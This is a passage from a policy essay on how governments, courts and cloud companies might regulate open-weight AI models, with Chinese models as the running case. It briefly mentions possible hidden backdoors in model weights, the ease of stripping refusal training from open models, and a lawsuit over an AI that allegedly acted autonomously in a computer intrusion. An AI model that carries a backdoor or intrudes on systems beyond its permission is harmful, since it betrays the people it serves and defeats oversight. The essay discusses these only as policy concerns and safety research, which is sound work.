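A government can stop its own staff from using a model without proving that anyone has broken the law. Christakis and Raj report that the US Defense Department, NASA, Congress and several American states restricted DeepSeek after R1's release. They also list bans on government devices in Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada and several European countries. Governments can impose such bans quickly and enforce them on their own staff, but the bans protect government information, not private users.

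Procurement rules extend further, because companies that want government contracts have to follow them. In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees began an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They wrote to DoorDash in July (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026). In that letter they acknowledged that such models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

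The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes an inquiry into national security and cybersecurity risks from models made by companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. The inquiry itself does not restrict anyone, so Congress would have to pass a law or an agency adopt a rule to keep such models out of contractors' work.

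A ban on Chinese models is harder to apply to contractors than to government devices. Senator Tom Cotton, who called for a contractor ban in July, pointed out in a letter published by his office that large defence contractors write software with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Moonshot's Kimi. A contractor can therefore depend on a Chinese model without having chosen one. An effective rule would have to make suppliers disclose which models their products contain.

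Cotton argues on security grounds that Chinese developers may have hidden backdoors in their weights and that audits offer little assurance, as Semafor reports in *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Testing cannot rule out backdoors, which is a good reason to keep such models out of weapons systems but a weaker reason to keep them out of a food-delivery company, especially one that runs the weights on American servers. A ban by nationality would also exclude a well-tested Chinese model while admitting an untested American one. If the aim is safety, a government could instead require test results and a record of past incidents from every supplier.

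### Cloud companies as checkpoints

A regulator usually learns about a risky model from its developer, a whistleblower or an accident. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the companies that rent out computing power as another source. They would protect models from theft, record who uses large amounts of computing power, check customers' identities and activities, and sometimes refuse service to customers who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering.

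The proposal depends on what a cloud company can see without reading its customers' data. Heim and colleagues think the company could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computation the work takes. It would need direct access to the customer's code and data to verify what data the customer trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

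Customers may object to even this much monitoring, since a record of computing use can reveal a company's plans to a host that competes with it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all both rent out computers and develop AI models. Heim and colleagues would limit the records to high-level information and the checks to very large customers. They hope new techniques will let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

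Foreign governments also object that requiring American cloud companies to report on their customers could give the US government information about, for example, a German firm's activities in a Frankfurt data centre. Customers might move to local cloud companies, or to countries with no such rules, so Heim and colleagues consider it essential that several countries adopt them.

The United States came close to adopting part of the proposal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that trained a powerful model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. A California bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but the governor vetoed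 it in September 2024.

The November 2026 rule on chip exports includes ownership checks, but data-centre operators do not have to ask whether a customer's model is safe. The EU's AI Act does not require cloud companies to identify customers or report risky use.

A reporting duty aimed at the largest training runs would also miss most fine-tuning. Biden's order set an initial reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, 500 times what the Singapore company used in the running case. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips could do that company's fine-tuning in two months. Cloud companies would have to monitor a great many ordinary customers to detect a job that small, which would make the privacy objection much stronger.

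### Making the reachable company answer

Holding a local company responsible is fairest when it chose the model and what to use it for. A clinic that lets a chatbot advise patients profits from doing so, knows who will rely on the advice, and can test the chatbot or choose another. If the clinic were not liable, it could save money by buying from whichever supplier was hardest to sue, and its patients would bear the risk.

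A repository or app store is much less directly involved in the harm than a local deployer. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and cannot test them all. If a host risks liability for keeping a model and loses almost nothing by deleting it, it has an incentive to delete lawful models too. The developer may then lose its users without a hearing.

Christakis therefore objects to making Apple and Google decide complicated questions of data protection law. His alternative, summarised in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, is to use data protection law's own powers first, and a binding Article 9 order only against companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate. An order takes longer to prepare than a notice, but the authority has to take responsibility for it, and somebody can appeal. His proposal is convincing for disputed questions, but a notice is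 still useful when the illegality is obvious, as with an app that makes fake nudes of children.

The Berlin case also shows that large platforms do not always remove everything an authority complains about, but their incentives may be changing. In *Russmedia*, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2025 that an online marketplace could not rely on the usual liability protection for hosts to avoid its data protection duties over an advertisement. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe’s Rules for Online Speech* expects courts to become more open to similar claims against other hosts. Someone whose personal details a model had memorised might then sue the repository that offers it. According to the Berlin commissioner's annual report, removing such details can require deleting or retraining the model and every published copy, which no repository could do.

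### The Singapore company's German business customers

Suppose a German clinic uses the Singapore company's service to answer patients' questions. The EU has not recognised Singapore as giving personal data adequate protection, so the clinic needs safeguards, such as standard contract terms, to send health data there. The objection to Kamp's argument about DeepSeek does not apply here, because a company in the EU is sending the data. If the safeguards are missing, a German regulator can order the clinic to stop sending the data and can collect a fine if it doesn't. A patient harmed by the advice can sue the clinic in Germany, and the clinic can try to recover the money from the Singapore company under their contract. If enough German businesses threatened to cancel, the company would have a commercial reason to correct its service. But someone who subscribed to the service directly would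 have no German business to sue.

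## Holding open-weight developers to their safety commitments

Orders against local companies can limit where people use a model, but only the developer can change how it trains and tests the next one. Many developers have promised to train and test their models safely. Whether anyone can enforce those promises depends on whom the developers made them to and which law applies.

### Who can enforce each commitment

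At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies that set limits on acceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within those limits, which for an open-weight developer means not publishing the weights. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.AI) signed, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, joined later. The policies were due by February 2025. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies that year, none of them Chinese. The companies that missed the deadline were not penalized. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, which cannot fine them either.

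In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They don't promise any particular measure to address it. Their promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control" doesn't cover copies on other people's computers.

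Mistral, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Black Forest Labs, which all publish some weights, signed the Paris Call, as did the repository Hugging Face. No Chinese company signed. The lists of signatories differ because the text stayed open for endorsement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked force.

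Another pledge followed within a month. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI have published weights and Anthropic has not. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audit reports. They were already doing some of these things (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).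 The Accord's text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

The companies have since accepted deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a developer could meet both deadlines and still publish a model before anybody had audited it.

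The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding under the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency, copyright and safety describe ways to meet those duties, and developers may choose other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can fine a signatory that ignores the Code only if it has also breached the Act.

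The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, PPC Land reports. No Chinese developer is on the list, and Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations signed, including Meta. According to Huxiu, signing EU codes to gain European customers could lead China to limit the export of these companies' best weights, while staying out makes compliance more expensive and gives them less say in the rules.

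Finally, a developer can write its own safety policy. Meta's February 2025 policy would restrict a model to a small research team if the model significantly helped someone towards a catastrophic attack. But a developer can change its policy whenever it likes. OpenAI's April 2025 policy expressly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Z.AI helped write its open-weight risk framework in 2026, more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

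| Commitment | Open-weight developers that made it | Chinese developers | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Meta, Mistral, Google, Microsoft and others | Z.AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | Bad publicity |
| Paris Call (2026) | Mistral, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, Black Forest Labs | None | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord (2026) | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, xAI | None | Political pressure; no set penalty |
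| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and others | None | Closer scrutiny; a fine if the company also broke the AI Act |
| The developer's own policy | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Z.AI helped write a framework | Nothing, unless another law applies |

### When a promise becomes a duty

A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived the people who relied on it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv settled by agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

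Such a settlement can make the next broken promise much more expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after breaking promises about its users' privacy. The FTC later found that Facebook had violated the order, and the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

It is unclear how willing the FTC is to use this power against AI developers. Duball noticed that Trump omitted the FTC from his list of agencies that would deal with misused models. But Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines.

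Under EU consumer law, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct, breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in that code, and so leads them to a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date would probably qualify as firm and verifiable, but the Paris Call's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" probably would not. In Germany, consumer associations and competitors can sue over such practices, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator. Collecting money from a developer with no European assets would still be difficult.

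Securities law separately protects investors from misleading company statements. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company that had been hacked, partly over a website statement about its security practices. In 2024 a judge let that part of the case continue because the statement was specific, but threw out the claims about vaguer publicity. The agency dropped the case in 2025, so no court made a final decision on whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

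This gives companies a reason to be frank about danger. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Shareholders who have read that warning will find it hard to claim the company hid the risk. The Chinese open-weight developers Z.AI and MiniMax have sold shares in Hong Kong since January 2026, and Hong Kong law penalises false statements that induce people to invest. Investors there may therefore have a better claim over a false safety promise than the people the model harms.

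Contracts are a more direct way to enforce safety commitments, except for people who download weights under a standard open-source licence. A company buying a hosted service or a government buying software can require the supplier to follow its published safety policy, and can sue if it doesn't.

A statute can also require a developer to follow its own policy, as California's SB 53 does for the largest developers. The developer still decides much of what the policy contains, so a cautious company might promise less. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but private lawyers are trying to use the law too. Duball reports that lawyers in a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion accuse OpenAI of breaking a state law on computer intrusion, and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously.

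### Duties before and after release

Making a duty legally binding achieves little if the developer can no longer carry it out. With open weights, whether the developer can do so depends mainly on whether the duty applies before or after the weights are released.

| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer can correct a dangerous model or decide not to publish it | Anyone can test the model, but a bad result comes too late to prevent copying |
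| Filtering the training data | Possible, if the developer plans it before training | Helps only with the next model |
| Documentation | An authority can demand it as a condition of release | The developer can correct it, but users may not look |
| Monitoring use | Possible in a limited trial | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| Updating | The developer can change every copy | Reaches only people who install the new version |
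| Withdrawal and recall | The developer can cancel the release | Works only against companies that cooperate or that an authority can reach |

A useful test has to account for how people will modify the model after downloading it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this copy did not reach the high-risk threshold in its own policy. Testing only the release version, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, would have revealed much less.

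Staged release provides another check. The EU Code suggests that a developer could first offer a model to selected users and hold back the weights until it has seen how they use the model. This loses little if the model proves safe, since the developer can still publish the weights a few months later.

Advance review is voluntary in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 allows 30 days for it, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as a collaboration with American companies, so it doesn't cover Chinese developers. Reviewers can measure within 30 days whether a model can hack or help with weapons, but a developer would need far longer to retrain a large model without the data that gave it those abilities. A rule on training data therefore has to apply before training begins, when the authority may not know that the model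 exists.

Some duties continue after release but become less useful. The AI Act requires developers to keep a model's documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use. A developer can comply by adding a warning to the download page, but someone who has already downloaded the model will probably never see it.

### What a recall can still do

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return, or to take it out of service or disable it. If the Commission applies the same idea to a model, the developer has to make a real effort but doesn't have to retrieve every copy, which would be impossible.

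In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them within about a day, when it realised that it had skipped the toxicity tests Microsoft required before release. By then, other users had copied the files and posted them again. A recall that follows months of investigation would therefore come too late to remove a popular model from circulation.

A recall order can still require the developer to stop offering new downloads on the official page and stop running the model on its own service. The developer can also ask the cloud companies that host the model to remove it. These companies have reason to agree because they have customers and reputations to protect, and their removal matters because the largest open models are hard to run without them. To help repositories find copies, the developer can publish a hash, which is a short code computed from a file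 and practically unique to that file. A hash only identifies exact copies, since changing a single weight produces a different one.

Businesses using the model need to hear about the recall. A developer that makes people register before downloading, as Meta does with Llama, can notify everyone who registered. Once a business has been notified, it can no longer plausibly argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger, so it could lose a lawsuit if it ignores the notice. Private users who want the model for something harmful have no such reason to delete it.

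In the running example, the Commission could order the Chinese developer to recall its model. If the developer obeyed, the US repository would stop offering the files from the official page, but the Singapore company would still have its copy. The company might switch to a safer version because German customers could cite the recall against it. If the developer ignored the order, a German authority would have to act against the Singapore service directly.

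### Safeguards built into the weights

Since a developer can't reliably change a model after publishing it, researchers have looked for safeguards that keep working when other people control the model. Most open models are taught late in training to refuse dangerous requests, and Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that current techniques don't adequately prevent people from removing those refusals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is more promising.

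O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and, for some of them, removed text that could help with biological weapons from the training data. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, which a second program then assessed. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects.

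The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training text, so the result is more reassuring about people with modest resources than about a government or a large company. Even so, a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for example through a search tool.

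Later experiments suggest that developers can filter training data more precisely. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less computation, and the method worked better on larger models. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues trained models to store unwanted knowledge in a separate group of weights, which the developer can delete before release. Relearning that knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did when a standard method was used to remove it from a finished model. All of these models were much smaller than the ones regulators worry about.

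Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, and the model Moonshot published was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

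Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biology. Making a pathogen depends on specialised facts, many of which appear in a limited set of texts. Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to finding mistakes, and a model that can repair software has to understand how software fails. Removing all of that skill and understanding would ruin a coding model. The test score also doesn't show how easily someone could restore the missing skills.

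Moonshot's decision still matters because the Chinese developer accepted a worse score on a test that many customers care about, with no known obligation to do so. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI that generates malicious code by itself, which may have been another reason for the decision.

For an enforcer, filtering has a practical advantage over promises about monitoring, because an authority can check it by testing the published weights.

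### Whether to restrict open weights

The case for conditions on release is that publication is irreversible. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers can achieve many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access.

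Opponents answer that the risk has to be compared with what people can already do without open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the added risk "marginal risk". If a model explains something that is already in a library or on the internet, keeping its weights secret achieves little. The paper found that existing studies were too weak to show how much open models added to most kinds of misuse. This is the right comparison, but its result changes with each generation of models. A search engine can't give people the abilities of a model that passes 81% of a hacking test, so the studies available in 2024 provide little evidence about the risk from today's models.

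Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions would harm countries that cannot train their own models. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips needed for AI. Epoch AI estimates that about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance is in the United States. Open weights let a hospital in a poorer country adapt a model on its own computers without sending patients' data abroad.

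European companies began to feel a similar dependence in June 2026, when the US controls on two Anthropic models showed that they could lose access to a hosted model overnight. Huxiu reports that European businesses are increasingly using Chinese open models, partly because of this risk and partly because of the price. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek.

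Gomes also warns that restrictions may drive users towards unofficial copies and unsupervised suppliers. His evidence comes mostly from other settings, such as AI chip smuggling and employees' use of banned chatbots, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. He is more convincing when he points out that closed models are vulnerable too, because many developers let customers fine-tune them. But those developers can inspect a customer's training data and close the account, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

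Openness also helps safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models, so other researchers can look for weaknesses in them.

The two sides disagree less about ordinary models than they appear to. Few people who want conditions on release would stop a Brazilian hospital from downloading a medium-sized language model, and requiring developers to test their most capable models before release would not block that download. The disagreement is harder to resolve when a model fails the tests but would be valuable to millions of honest users. If the danger is limited to a narrow subject like biology, publishing a filtered version may be the best compromise. If the danger comes from general programming skill, no filtered version will satisfy both sides, and someone has to decide whether to publish the model at all.

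Conditions on release in one country may simply favour developers in another, as export controls may. The AI Act partly avoids this by applying to everyone who offers a model in Europe, but only as far as the Commission can enforce it against companies in China.

### Proposals for joint enforcement

Governments could begin by accepting each other's audits. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories, so European regulators can rely on an American inspector's report instead of inspecting a factory themselves. The two sides signed their first agreement in 1998, but the arrangement for medicines didn't cover every EU country until 2019, because each side first had to confirm that the other's inspectors were good enough.

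Open-weight models are unusually well suited to joint testing by authorities in different countries, because a downloaded copy doesn't change between tests. Authorities in Berlin and Tokyo, for example, can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file, then run the same tests and compare the results.

The main obstacle is that audits have no common standard. Under the White House Accord, each company sets its own minimum controls, so clean reports on two companies may mean quite different things. The Paris Call commits its signatories to common evaluation standards and to publishing results in one format, which mutual recognition needs, but its signatories do not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Recognising a foreign audit saves an authority from repeating the work, but if the audit shows a serious danger, the authority must still find a way to make the developer act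 on it.

An international monitoring body would go further. Gomes compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. Its inspectors count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Anyone can copy model weights, so Gomes would monitor the computing hardware instead. Chips could produce a signed record of what they had run (attestation), so inspectors could confirm a company's account without seeing all its secrets.

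This could work for training the largest models, which takes thousands of chips in a few big data centres. It would be much less effective for copies running on older or privately owned machines. Gomes acknowledges that existing hardware lacks these features and that the records could threaten civil liberties. An AI monitoring body would be most useful before release, when there is still only one set of weights to inspect.

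It would also need both the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but days later Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything, because America was ahead (Rugaber and colleagues). China has been promoting its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. The following July, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported an agreement on a global AI body. Two rival bodies with different members could share research, but neither could inspect the other side's developers.

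On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN's existing scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but can't inspect companies or give them orders.

In a year, governments negotiating a UN framework might well agree on a common definition of a serious incident and a standard form for reporting test results. An agreement that let foreign inspectors test a model before its release would take much longer, and would depend mostly on the United States and China. The Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, and reached agreement partly by letting each country decide how to apply it to private companies. A UN framework would need the consent of many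 more governments, including ones that see open models as their best chance of having AI at all.
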